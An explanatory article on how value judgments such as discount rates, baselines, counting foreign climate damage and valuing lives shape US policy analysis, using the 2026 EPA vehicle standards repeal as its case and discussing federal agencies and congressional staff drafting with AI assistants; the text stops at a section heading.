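# Hidden value judgments in AI-generated policy analysis and how assistants can make them visible

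## Where value judgments enter policy analysis, and where assistants are used

Policy analysis estimates what a law, tax or regulation would do and whether its effects are worth having. Most such estimates depend partly on value judgments, which are choices that evidence cannot settle, such as how much weight to give people who are not yet born. An AI assistant (a general-purpose language model such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok) makes some of these judgments itself when it writes an analysis and takes others from its sources. The reader may see only the result. A value judgment is hidden when it shapes the result and nobody has told the reader that there was a choice.

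### One repeal, two verdicts

In February 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and their legal basis, the 2009 finding that such emissions endanger the public. EPA claimed that American households and businesses would gain as much as $1 trillion over 25 years. *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026), from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, instead estimates a loss to society of $710 billion through 2050 for light-duty vehicles alone.

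The two analyses share some assumptions, including the end of federal subsidies for plug-in cars, but differ in what they count. EPA put no price on the additional greenhouse gases, arguing that one repeal changes global temperature by less than the uncertainty in the estimates. Resources for the Future priced them at $1.4 trillion. EPA also counted only the first two and a half years of an owner's fuel savings from a more efficient vehicle. It reasoned that the standards push people into vehicles they do not want and that this loss cancels most of the later savings. Resources for the Future modelled that loss directly and estimated it at $114 billion, while EPA's shortcut implies $665 billion.

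The fuel assumption alone can reverse the verdict. In *EPA's deregulatory claim doesn't survive its own cost-benefit analysis*, a commentary for the Niskanen Center think tank, Tsai (2026) compared scenarios from EPA's own technical document. The repeal costs society $180 billion if the analyst counts fuel over a vehicle's lifetime, but brings a gain of $790 billion if the analyst counts only two and a half years of fuel.

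This dispute is partly about facts. EPA cited six studies of how buyers weigh future fuel costs, with estimates ranging from 16 to 101 percent of the true amount, and both Tsai and Resources for the Future accuse the agency of misreading the research. But even if everyone agreed that a typical buyer considers only about a fifth of a car's future fuel costs, an analyst would still have to decide whether that is a preference to respect or a mistake whose cost should be counted, and surveys of car buyers can't settle that question.

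### Parameters, estimates and words

Analysts make a modelling choice whenever they decide how to turn a question into a calculation. A choice is a value judgment when data alone cannot settle it and it depends on what someone thinks matters or which errors they think are worse. Many modelling choices, such as whether to work in 2022 or 2024 dollars, involve no values. Value judgments enter policy work through ethical parameters, disputed empirical estimates, and choices of words and emphasis.

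An ethical parameter is a number that represents a moral position. The usual example is how much weight to give future people. An analyst who discounts damage by 3 percent for each year of delay counts a dollar of harm a century from now as about five cents. This is the easiest kind of value judgment to catch if the analyst publishes the number, because anyone can redo the calculation with a different one.

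A disputed empirical estimate has a true value that nobody knows well. Choosing which figure to enter involves a value judgment because each option risks a different error. In 2017 the first Trump administration reanalysed the Clean Water Rule, an Obama-era regulation on which waters federal law protects. According to SEJ (2017), a news digest of the Society of Environmental Journalists, it kept the old costs but cut the benefits by 85 to 90 percent, so the benefits no longer exceeded the costs. One dispute was whether studies of what people would pay to protect wetlands had become too old to use. Writers at Resources for the Future argued that age was no compelling reason to enter zero, since public support for protecting ecosystems had held steady or grown, but they acknowledged that few studies had looked at small upstream waters. Entering zero risks losing wetlands that people value,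 while entering a figure borrowed from larger waters risks making landowners pay for benefits that may not exist. An analyst who chooses between them decides, knowingly or not, which mistake is worse.

Words and emphasis can convey a judgment without changing any number. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the vehicle repeal describes the earlier policy as a push towards "EV mandates". The Regulatory Review's *EPA's Repeal of the Endangerment Finding Will Cost Society* (2026), written by two lawyers, calls the standards "vehicle pollution limits". Each phrase has some basis, because the standards limited emissions and manufacturers would have complied partly by selling more plug-in cars. But a reader who sees only one phrase gets one side of the argument before reaching the first dollar figure.

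### Can analysts leave the judgments to others?

Philosophers of science have long argued over whether analysts can stick to the facts and leave the values to elected officials. Much of the argument goes back to Richard Rudner's 1953 article "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments". Rudner observed that evidence never proves a hypothesis outright, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. In his example, the claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient requires far more evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. He concluded that because accepting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job, judging the seriousness of errors is too. Philosophers call the chance of being wrong in this way inductive risk.

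Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, given the evidence, rather than accept it. Whoever has to act then weighs that probability against how bad each possible mistake would be. Jeffrey added that scientists could not do this weighing properly themselves, because one finding informs many decisions and the same error is more serious in some than in others. In a policy setting, the analyst would report a 70 percent chance that a rule's benefits exceed its costs, and the minister would decide whether that is high enough to adopt the rule.

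Rudner had anticipated part of this. To report a probability of 70 percent is to accept the hypothesis that 70 is the right figure, and somebody has to decide when the evidence for that figure is sufficient. Defenders of Jeffrey can answer that holding a degree of belief differs from accepting a claim about it, and they may well be right on that narrow point. Heather Douglas's version of the argument is harder to answer because it concerns work done before anyone has a probability to report. In "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000), she examined studies of dioxin, an industrial contaminant, in which pathologists judged which slides of rat livers showed tumours. Different pathologists classified the same slides differently. Counting borderline slides as tumours tends to overstate the danger, while counting them as healthy tends to understate it, and the totals enter every later calculation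 as data. In her 2009 book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, Douglas argued that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may never replace evidence.

Part of Jeffrey's proposal still holds up. The philosopher Gregor Betz argued in 2013 that scientists can hedge a claim until what remains is beyond reasonable doubt, for example by giving a range or making the result conditional on an assumption. An analyst who writes that the vehicle repeal gains $790 billion on one way of counting fuel and loses $180 billion on another lets the reader judge which way to count it. Nobody can do this for every choice in a long analysis, though, so someone still has to decide which few deserve it.

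### Incredible certitude, and who can see the choice

Much published analysis does the opposite. In "Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude" (2011), the economist Charles Manski criticised the habit of reporting a single number when it depends on assumptions with little support. Stronger assumptions give a more precise answer but make it less believable. He objected that analysts report the precise answer without acknowledging the loss of credibility. One of his main examples was a projection by the Congressional Budget Office, the nonpartisan agency that estimates what bills cost. In March 2010 the office projected that the pending health care legislation would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. That figure depended on how millions of patients, employers and insurers would respond to a new system, but the office gave no range for it.

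Manski called this a conventional certitude, a number that everyone agrees to treat as settled whether or not anyone believes it. He used the term "dueling certitudes" for cases where rival analysts confidently publish figures based on incompatible assumptions, which describes the $1 trillion gain and the $710 billion loss fairly well.

EPA calculated a range of net effects for its repeal under eight scenarios, the Daily Herald reported, and a spokesperson defended the work by pointing to the different fuel prices, consumer valuations and discount rates it covered. But officials publicised $1.3 trillion in savings. EPA's fact sheet gives that figure with no offsetting cost and directs readers to the full analysis for more. The costs in that analysis range from hundreds of billions of dollars to more than $1.4 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says Climate Repeal Saves $1.3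 Trillion. EPA Math Differs* (2026).

Whether a value judgment is hidden therefore depends on the reader. The analyst may not disclose it at all, or may disclose it only in an appendix, where a specialist would find it but a busy legislator would not. Even a judgment stated openly can escape notice if the analyst words it as though no informed person disagreed. When analysts use an assistant, they may be unaware of the judgment themselves. An economist who cuts off fuel savings after two and a half years at least knows about the cutoff. A staffer who asks an assistant for the net benefits of a repeal may pass on the figure without learning that there was a choice about how to count fuel savings.

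### Assistants in agencies and in Congress

US agencies have moved quickly to adopt these tools. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites a government inventory of 3,611 uses of AI across the federal agencies, 445 of them categorized as "high-impact." The best documented plan to write rules with AI is the Department of Transportation's. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department intended to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was unpublished at the time. At a demonstration for more than 100 employees, the presenter put Gemini's share of the writing at 80 to 90 percent. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that "good enough" was the standard.

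One employee recalled the presenter describing most of a rule's preamble as "word salad". An agency uses the preamble to explain why it chose one standard over another, so a reader would look there for value judgments.

Other agencies use AI for narrower tasks. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that classifies each public comment as supporting, opposing or neutral toward a proposed rule, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) notes that the Treasury has reported a tool that can pick out regulations to rescind and draft the documents. In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting office, proposed the most ambitious use, which was to rescind half of all federal regulations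 with AI. The plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each proposal, according to Ascher and Lewis in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*. The expected wave of rescissions had not arrived when they wrote.

Even a seemingly clerical task like sorting comments for and against a rule can turn into counting votes. *AI-Generated Regulations* (Raso 2025) compared a final rule drafted by a generative model with the one the Department of Transportation issued. The model's recommendations followed the number of commenters on each side more than the strength of their evidence. How far a regulator should defer to numbers is a value judgment, and someone reading only the draft would have had trouble noticing it. The paper dates from January 2025, many model generations ago, so it is a better guide to what officials should check than to how current models behave.

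In Congress, staffers and outside groups are drafting bills with Claude and ChatGPT, as Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, relates from reporting by Politico. Four staffers described the practice as becoming routine in the House. Much of the resulting text goes to the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into statutory language. They prepared 30,494 bills in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, nearly three times as many as members introduced. A person who has advised the office said that its lawyers spend longer repairing AI-drafted bills than they would spend writing them from scratch. Companies are also selling legislators tools that analyse bills as well as write them, according to McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*

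The lawyers can fix legal errors. But if a sponsor's request was vague and the assistant filled in an income threshold or a definition, the lawyers may have no way to tell that the sponsor never chose it.

### Undisclosed use and the courts

Congress requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, but agencies do not acknowledge using AI in particular rules. Bridget Dooling, who teaches administrative law at Ohio State University, examines the consequences in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how agencies make rules, courts can strike down a rule that does not come from reasoned decision-making. A litigant who wants to argue that an agency improperly left its reasoning to AI must first know that the agency used it, but AI-generated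 text can pass for a civil servant's. Under the presumption of regularity, courts also assume that officials did their jobs properly unless a challenger shows otherwise, and showing this requires facts that only the agency holds.

Agencies have little reason to disclose those facts. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, think a court is unlikely to examine how an agency used AI if the published rule answers significant comments and gives coherent reasons. However, a judge who already distrusts the agency's reasons might rule against it after learning that it used AI. If they are right, an agency loses nothing by staying silent and takes some risk by disclosing. Jones and Ünel nevertheless recommend disclosure. They also suggest that an agency may be in a stronger legal position if its AI system sets out three possible standards, with the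 case for and against each, and the agency chooses one, than if it adopts a single machine-proposed standard without further explanation.

Courts have long required an agency that relies on a computer model to explain the model's assumptions and methods. Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* argues that these cases support asking for the same explanation of language models. Ascher's organisation, Governing for Impact, asked the Office of Personnel Management in a public comment which AI product, if any, it had used on a proposed rule, what prompts it had used, and what staff had done with the outputs. Ascher concedes that the legal duty to explain may not cover every use.

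Even a successful demand for records could produce nothing if the agency never created any. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies that create no records of their AI interactions shield their decisions from oversight. Other documents exist but remain unavailable. PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA's Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026) describes two advocacy groups' attempt to obtain EPA's assessments of its own high-impact AI tools.

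Dooling, in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, doubts that human review of AI drafts, the usual reassurance, is enough for rulemaking, which she describes as a cascade of "values-driven choices". A busy editor tends to accept a draft's framing. Dooling also notes that judges sometimes discover that a decision is wrong only when they try to write out the reasons. Ascher, who compares the assistant to a junior employee whose work a manager checks, is more hopeful, provided that officials instruct the model to flag contested claims and reviewers see the prompts along with the output.

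### Better justifications or better decisions

Caputo believes that AI could make agencies easier to oversee. He argues that complex problems call for expert agencies, but that expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, Congress and the public to follow. The layers of legal procedure added in response have themselves become a burden. Changing one number in EPA's standard for fine soot took three years and involved 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble. Caputo argues that assistants could make such a record easier to understand, partly by showing the assumptions behind a conclusion. In exchange, he wants agencies to keep a dossier on every AI system they use in a decision, to go through new procedure when a model update amounts to changing a rule, and to earn deference from courts by auditing their systems.

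In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, the economist James Broughel (2026) objects that Caputo assumes the reasoning an agency presents is the reasoning it actually used. If officials settle a policy for other reasons and write the justification afterwards, a better writing tool makes the justification look better without changing the decision. Jones and Ünel lend this objection some support, since they describe agencies as nearly finalising rules before they take comments.

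Broughel adds that AI may damage the information agencies receive. A detailed comment used to cost money, which was a sign that its sender had something at stake. Once anyone can generate one, agencies may discount them all, and people with real knowledge may lose their reason to write. He proposes reforming institutions so that agencies answer for outcomes.

In a note printed with Broughel's essay, Caputo grants that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reform is probably necessary. He replies that the incentives could come from outside the agencies. Congress, courts and the public could use advanced AI to examine agency decisions directly, and an agency that expects this has reason to prepare for it.

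The vehicle repeal partly supports each of them. Reporters had compared EPA's cost and savings figures within a day of the rule's official publication, which is the kind of scrutiny Caputo hopes to make easy and routine. But by then EPA had already adopted the repeal and chosen which number to announce. Caputo's answer also depends on the overseers' own assistants. When a committee staffer asks an assistant to list the assumptions that matter in an agency's analysis, the assistant decides which ones to leave out.

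## Estimating the costs and benefits of a regulation

A cost-benefit analysis converts a regulation's effects into dollars and subtracts the costs from the benefits. Since 1981, presidents have required US agencies to prepare one for major rules. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews the drafts, tells agencies how to do it in Circular A-4. The analyst describes the world without the rule, decides whose gains and losses count, estimates what compliance will cost, values any reduction in the risk of death, deals with effects that have no price, and converts future amounts into present values.

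Suppose a rule costs $1.5 billion now and yields $100 million a year in benefits for 30 years. The benefits add up to $3 billion, twice the cost, but a different choice at almost any step in the estimate can turn that net gain into a loss.

### The baseline

The baseline is the analyst's description of what would happen without the policy. Nobody can observe it, so the analyst has to forecast it.

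In 2024, EPA compared adopting new vehicle standards with a baseline without them. It found that the standards would bring net benefits of about $2 trillion for cars and lighter trucks and $280 billion for heavy trucks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026). In 2026, EPA compared removing the standards with a baseline that included them, and its estimates ranged from a loss of $180 billion to a gain of $920 billion. The estimated changes in emissions were nearly equal in size, with a cut of 8.2 billion tons from adopting the standards and an increase of 8.3 billion tons from removing them. The dollar estimates did not match as closely because EPA changed both its forecasts and the list of effects it priced.

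Some of the changes to the baseline reflected events that had already happened, such as Congress ending the subsidies for electric vehicles, while others were forecasts. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the technical analysis behind the repeal, assumes cheap oil in two of its four scenarios, partly because the standard government projections did not reflect the president's policies to lower fuel prices. That assumption alone changes the result from a $180 billion loss to a $250 billion gain. An analyst who adopts it has assumed that the administration's energy policy will work. Resources for the Future points out that EPA's updated fuel prices also do not account for the Iran war.

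Without the subsidies, the heavy-truck industry no longer met the standards in EPA's model. EPA kept the electric and hydrogen trucks in the baseline anyway, including long-haul tractors that would take more than 15 years to pay for themselves. It acknowledged that manufacturers would more plausibly turn to hybrids or restrict sales of the highest-emitting trucks, but it modelled neither. Part of the claimed savings therefore comes from avoiding purchases that EPA doubted would happen.

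### Whose costs and benefits count

In the 2003 version of Circular A-4, OMB told agencies to focus on effects on "citizens and residents of the United States" and to report effects abroad separately. A 2023 revision made it easier to include effects on people abroad in the main estimate. The change matters most for greenhouse gases, since a ton emitted in Ohio does the same damage as one emitted in India, and most of that damage falls outside the emitting country.

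Supporters of the global scope argue from reciprocity. If every country counts only the harm to its own residents, each will cut emissions too little, and all will be worse off than if they had counted everyone. Opponents answer that a government owes its first duty to the people who elect it and pay for its rules. Some also doubt that the law permits counting harm abroad. The Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank in Ohio, raised an objection of this kind in *Repeal EPA Rule That Increases Prices for Cars & Trucks*, arguing that EPA had exceeded its authority by considering "foreign or global concerns".

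The economist Joseph Cordes, one of OMB's eight peer reviewers for the 2023 draft, looked for a middle position. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026) writes that the analyst can ask what Americans would pay to prevent harm to people elsewhere. He reads the research as showing that they would pay something, though perhaps less than a dollar for each dollar of benefit abroad. He would report global effects separately and as a range, with the full amount as the upper bound. Surveys could then help answer part of the question of how much weight to give those effects, but this approach still counts foreigners only to the extent that Americans care about them.

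Analysts usually price emissions using the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the damage from one more ton. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office found that federal estimates limited to damage inside the United States were about one-seventh of earlier estimates that counted damage worldwide.

### What compliance will cost

Analysts have to predict what a proposed rule will cost because nobody has complied with it yet. The companies that would have to comply usually know the most about the cost, but they also have a reason to overestimate it.

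Past forecasts give some reason to suspect that cost estimates run high. In "On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates" (2000), Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared forecasts with later assessments for 28 rules and found that agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated only three. But an analyst can't simply mark down industry's figures, because estimates of cost per unit, such as per ton of pollution removed, were too low about as often as too high for ordinary EPA and workplace safety rules. Total costs were lower than forecast largely because the rules accomplished less than expected, which suggests that the agencies overestimated the benefits too.

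Industry's views enter the vehicle analysis mainly through the assumption about how many years of fuel savings buyers will pay for. Manufacturers have consistently told EPA that the answer is two or three years, and EPA cites this, along with surveys of drivers and some academic estimates, to support its own figure of two and a half. It concedes that this figure is at the low end of the research. EPA also assumes that manufacturers comply without changing a vehicle's performance. It cites unpublished work suggesting that this overstates costs, because making vehicles smaller would often be cheaper than adding technology.

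The estimate of who pays depends on another assumption. EPA assumes that manufacturers pass every dollar of compliance cost on to buyers, so repeal cuts the price of a gasoline vehicle by about $2,400. Resources for the Future modelled how companies set prices and found a cut of $1,808, with much of the gain from repeal going to manufacturers as $864 billion in extra profit. Both organizations treat the compliance burden as real, but a headline about savings for families fits EPA's analysis much better.

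### The value of a lower risk of death

Many rules prevent deaths, and agencies put a dollar value on this benefit using the value of a statistical life, which is the total that many people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $130 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, that total is $13 million. The Department of Transportation set its figure at $13.2 million for 2023. Economists base most estimates on how much more workers earn in dangerous jobs.

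In their book *Priceless* (2004), Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling objected to pricing lives at all. Defenders of the method reply that an agency can't avoid setting a price, because if it rejects a rule that would have prevented deaths at a cost of $5 million each, it has implicitly valued each life at less than $5 million.

People who accept the method still disagree about age. In 2003 EPA tested an analysis that valued the lives of people over 70 at 37 percent less than those of younger adults, and abandoned the practice after public protest. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who later ran the OMB office that reviews regulations, defended counting years of life, arguing that a programme that saves young people saves more of what people value about living. Opponents think a government should protect each person equally, however long that person has left to live.

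Income raises a similar but less discussed problem. Richer people will pay more to avoid a given risk, so applying the method strictly would place a higher value on their safety. US agencies instead use an average for everyone. This is also a value judgment, but few readers notice it because few would want the alternative.

In the hypothetical rule, the benefit of $100 million a year might represent eight deaths avoided, valued at $12.5 million each. If the people at risk are old and the analyst counts years of life saved instead of deaths avoided, the yearly benefit could easily fall by half.

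### Effects without a price

If an analyst does not put a dollar value on an effect, it counts as zero in the total. In 2024 EPA valued both climate damage and the illness and death that fine particles and ozone cause, but in 2026 it valued neither. The Congressional Research Service reports that avoiding these health effects had made up a large portion of the standards' benefits. EPA said that the estimates involved "significant uncertainties" and that it needed confidence in them before using them in a rule.

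That reason has some merit, since a precise figure for a poorly understood effect can mislead. But uncertainty about a harm isn't evidence that the harm is zero. Resources for the Future estimated that repealing the vehicle and power plant standards together would cause about $780 billion in air-quality harm. EPA could also have shown a range, as it did for fuel savings, where the evidence is just as divided.

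The 2003 Circular's method for this situation is to ask how large the missing effect would have to be to change the conclusion. In EPA's scenario with two and a half years of fuel costs and ordinary oil prices, repeal produces a gain of $790 billion and adds 8.3 billion tons of emissions. The gain disappears if each ton does roughly $95 of damage, or somewhat more once the analyst discounts damage from later emissions. EPA's own 2023 estimate of worldwide damage was $190 a ton at a 2 percent discount rate, while the first Trump administration's estimate for the United States alone was $7 or less. A reader with those three numbers could see that the climate omission matters a great deal if the analysis counts harm worldwide, and rather little if it counts only harm in the United States.

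Analysts can describe unpriced effects in words, but those descriptions can also favor one side. EPA called the repeal's effects on employment "too speculative" to estimate, then added that lower costs would free companies to hire more people or raise wages. Its discussion of jobs omits the risk to electric vehicle and battery factories. Elsewhere in the same document, EPA cites a Princeton study that found these factories were at risk of cancellation or closure if the government removed both the standards and the tax credits.

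### The discount rate

The last step converts future amounts into present ones. A benefit of B dollars that arrives t years from now has a present value of B/(1+r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate. When the same benefit arrives at the end of every year for T years, the terms form a geometric series with the sum

present value = B × (1 − (1+r)^−T)/r

At a discount rate of 3 percent over 30 years, the formula multiplies the yearly benefit by 19.6. The invented rule's benefit of $100 million a year is worth $1.96 billion, and subtracting the $1.5 billion cost leaves a net benefit of about $460 million. The multiplier is 22.4 at 2 percent and 12.4 at 7 percent. The table gives the rule's net benefit in millions of dollars, first as described and then with one earlier choice changed at a time.

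| Version of the rule | 2% | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | +740 | +460 | −260 |
| 40% of benefits fall abroad and the analyst leaves them out | −160 | −320 | −760 |
| The analyst values each death avoided at half as much | −380 | −520 | −880 |
| Compliance turns out to cost $1.0 billion | +1,240 | +960 | +240 |

As described, the rule's benefits exceed its costs at discount rates of 2 and 3 percent but not at 7 percent, and the break-even rate is a little above 5 percent. If the analyst leaves out foreign benefits, the rule fails at all three rates. If industry's cost estimate was too high, it passes at all three. An analyst could therefore get a preferred answer without making an arithmetic error, and even one with no preference would have to choose a discount rate and decide which benefits and cost estimates to use.

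High discount rates make a rule look worse when its costs come before its benefits, so they usually favour repeal. In EPA's vehicle analysis, repeal saves money on technology when people buy vehicles but raises fuel spending for years afterwards. Raising the discount rate from 3 to 7 percent shrinks the technology savings by a third but halves the category that includes fuel. In the scenario that counts fuel over a vehicle's lifetime, this turns a $180 billion loss from repeal into an $89 billion gain.

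### Circular A-4 and the choice of rate

OMB originally told agencies to use a discount rate of 10 percent and lowered it to 7 percent in 1992. In 2003 it asked them to report results at both 3 and 7 percent. The 7 percent rate approximates the pre-tax return on private investment, which society gives up if a rule's costs displace investment. The 3 percent rate approximates the return that savers accept for postponing consumption, which is the relevant sacrifice if the costs displace consumption instead. For a rule like the invented one, the benefits exceed the costs at one of these rates but not at the other.

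In April 2023 OMB proposed a single default discount rate of 1.7 percent, based on the average return on government bonds over three decades. Cordes agreed that 7 percent was too high but objected that 1.7 percent implied more precision than anyone has, and that the three decades included years when the Federal Reserve had deliberately held interest rates down. He suggested a default of 3 percent, with 2 percent as the low alternative and 4 or 5 as the high one. The invented rule would pass at every rate in that range, though by only $37 million at 5 percent.

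OMB revised part of its draft. The final version, issued in November 2023, set the default discount rate at 2.0 percent and kept an option to weight benefits by income, as Xie records in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The Federal Reserve is not the only source of support for a rate that low. In 2017 the Council of Economic Advisers argued that real interest rates were in a long decline and that the 3 percent rate should come down to 2 percent at most. "Discounting Disentangled" (2018), by Moritz Drupp and colleagues, surveyed about 200 economists and found a median recommendation of 2 percent for long-term projects.

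OMB also changed how agencies should treat displaced investment. The analyst would first scale up any costs that fall on investment, to reflect the consumption it would have produced, and then discount everything at the lower rate, instead of running the whole calculation again at 7 percent. Cordes considered this correct in principle but doubted that agencies could apply it consistently without more worked examples.

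The British government's method makes the ethical part easier to see because it builds the rate from components. According to Cordes, these are 1.5 percent for preferring the present to the future and 2 percent for expected growth, since people who will be richer get less from an extra dollar. At the total of 3.5 percent, the invented rule gains about $340 million. Events can prove the growth forecast wrong, but they can't disprove the 1.5 percent, at least to the extent that it expresses how much a government should care about people who live later. Environmentalists who want low rates share this concern with the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group that found significant shortcomings in the draft. Its *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget* describes the discount rate as "a normative policy choice made by the analyst".

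The 2023 version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules from January 1, 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). Later that month, an executive order rescinded it and restored the 2003 text. The 2003 rates of 3 and 7 percent have applied since, and EPA used them for the vehicle repeal. OMB does not appear to have published a draft of another revision as of early December 2026. Cost-benefit analysis and OMB's role are still debated, including this autumn at the Hamilton Project's *Reforming regulation* (2026), an event with New York University's Tax Law Center. The economist Donald Kenkel, who commented on the 2023 draft, expects the main disputes, such as whether an analysis should measure economic efficiency alone or people's welfare more broadly, to remain central whichever version is in force.

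### EPA's savings and its critics

The vehicle repeal involves most of these disputes. EPA reported the following net effects through 2055, in billions of dollars. A minus sign means repeal costs society more than it saves.

| EPA scenario | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oil prices, lifetime fuel costs | −180 | +89 |
| Low oil prices, lifetime fuel costs | +250 | +320 |
| Ordinary oil prices, 2.5 years of fuel costs | +790 | +600 |
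| Low oil prices, 2.5 years of fuel costs | +920 | +680 |

EPA's analysis is more careful than its publicity. The agency thinks buyers probably overlook future fuel costs to some extent and also partly prefer other features, such as faster acceleration. It therefore presents the scenarios as bounds, in which counting lifetime fuel costs overstates the cost of repeal and counting only two and a half years of them understates it. On that reading, the analysis at a 3 percent discount rate and ordinary oil prices does not settle whether repeal brings a gain or a loss, even before climate or health effects are counted.

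Some people with no stake in the repeal support part of EPA's caution about fuel savings. Cordes warned in his review of Circular A-4 that regulators may be as prone to bias as the consumers they want to correct. He asked agencies to state which benefits depend on the claim that people choose badly. EPA's 2024 analysis counted the full fuel savings, so it also took a position on whether car buyers know what they want.

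The critics think EPA's errors go beyond judgment. A group of economists published *Correcting the Logic Behind the 2026 US Vehicle Emissions Standard Rollback* in Science in August. According to St. John's *Trump administration relied on flawed logic to justify scrapping vehicle emission rules* (2026), they found mistakes in how the agency handled fuel savings, technology prices and mileage, and concluded that correcting them would wipe out the projected gain. The corrected result is a net loss of $670 billion, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026). The economists also observe that administrations since 2000 have tightened, loosened and again tightened the standards, each claiming support from a formal cost-benefit analysis.

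Resources for the Future estimates that repeal would produce a net loss of $710 billion because it counts $1.4 trillion in climate damage. In its model, repeal leaves consumers $170 billion worse off and manufacturers $864 billion better off, so without climate damage the result would be a gain of about $690 billion. That is fairly close to EPA's $790 billion, even though the Resources for the Future estimate leaves out trucks and treats fuel savings quite differently. If the analyst counted only a seventh of the climate damage, in line with the ratio the Government Accountability Office found between domestic and worldwide damage, the result would be a gain of nearly $500 billion before any health effects. The two organisations also disagree about how car buyers think, but that matters far less to the result than whether to put a price on harm that falls largely on other countries and later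 generations.

### What comes with a single figure

If a user asks an assistant how much the repeal saves, the answer may well be $1.3 trillion, the figure officials publicised. That figure combines $1.09 trillion in vehicle technology with $200 billion in charging equipment. McDonald (2026) points out in *EPA’s Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory ‘Savings’* that it includes none of the standards' benefits. It therefore omits the extra fuel drivers will buy. The figure also depends on a 3 percent discount rate, and at 7 percent the savings come to $850 billion. In its baseline, trucking companies keep buying vehicles that take 15 years to pay off.

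An assistant that answers with the $710 billion loss adopts a different set of choices, including a price for worldwide climate damage and the decision to leave out trucks. Naming the source helps readers who know the organisation's methods, but most readers don't know them.

Looking up the official rules may not fix the problem. An assistant that searches for the government's current discount rates could find OMB (2026), a March memo that updates the rates in Circular A-94. The memo states that those rates do not apply to regulatory analysis, but an assistant that copies only the numbers would miss the warning. It could also find the 2023 version of Circular A-4, apply 2 percent, and describe the result as standard federal practice nearly two years after that stopped being true.

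## Simulating who gains and who loses

A single net benefit figure doesn't show who gains and who loses, which is usually what people most want to know about tax and benefit changes. Analysts find out with a microsimulation, which applies tax and benefit rules to a representative sample of households. This usually produces a distribution table showing the average gain or loss for each income group, from poorest to richest.

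### From tax returns to a table

The main US scorekeepers, the bodies that estimate the effects of bills, are the Treasury, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT). All three run microsimulations. The Tax Policy Center, a research group run by the Urban Institute and the Brookings Institution, explains its own similar model in *Brief Description of the Tax Model* (2026).

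The model currently starts from a public file of anonymised tax returns for 2006, which staff adjusted to represent the population of 2011. Returns leave out people who don't file and most of what anyone owns or buys. The staff therefore add non-filers from a Census Bureau survey and estimate wealth, spending and health insurance from other surveys. Then they age the sample. They raise incomes in line with CBO's forecasts and change how many real households each record represents until the totals match official figures. A calculator works out each record's tax with and without the reform, and the staff sort the records by income and average the results. For each group,

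change in after-tax income = Σ w × (T − T′) / Σ w × (Y − T)

where w is the number of households a record represents, Y is its income, T is its tax without the reform and T′ its tax with it. The analyst has to decide what belongs in Y and T, which people make up one record, and whether to report this ratio or another.

### One tax cut, several verdicts

Suppose one household earns $30,000 and pays $1,000 in tax, while another earns $300,000 and pays $60,000. A reform cuts the first household's tax by $600 and the second's by $9,000.

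| Measure | Household earning $30,000 | Household earning $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in dollars | $600 | $9,000 |
| Cut as a share of tax paid | 60% | 15% |
| Rise in after-tax income | 2.1% | 3.8% |
| Share of all tax, before | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| Share of all tax, after | 0.8% | 99.2% |

A supporter can truthfully say that the poorer household's tax bill falls by a far larger percentage and that the richer household ends up paying a larger share of all tax. It is also true, as an opponent can say, that 94 percent of the money goes to the richer household, whose income also grows faster.

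The Tax Policy Center publishes several such measures but considers the percentage change in after-tax income the most informative. If everyone's after-tax income rises by the same percentage, the relative distribution stays the same. The reform is regressive by that standard because the richer household's after-tax income rises from 8.3 to 8.4 times the poorer one's.

The percentage cut in tax can mislead, because a household whose tax bill falls from $10 to nothing gets a 100 percent cut but is barely better off. Using the percentage change in after-tax income also involves a value judgment. A reform that raised both households' incomes by 2 percent would give one $580 and the other $4,800, which is neutral only if gains are judged in proportion to income.

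### Baseline, income and household

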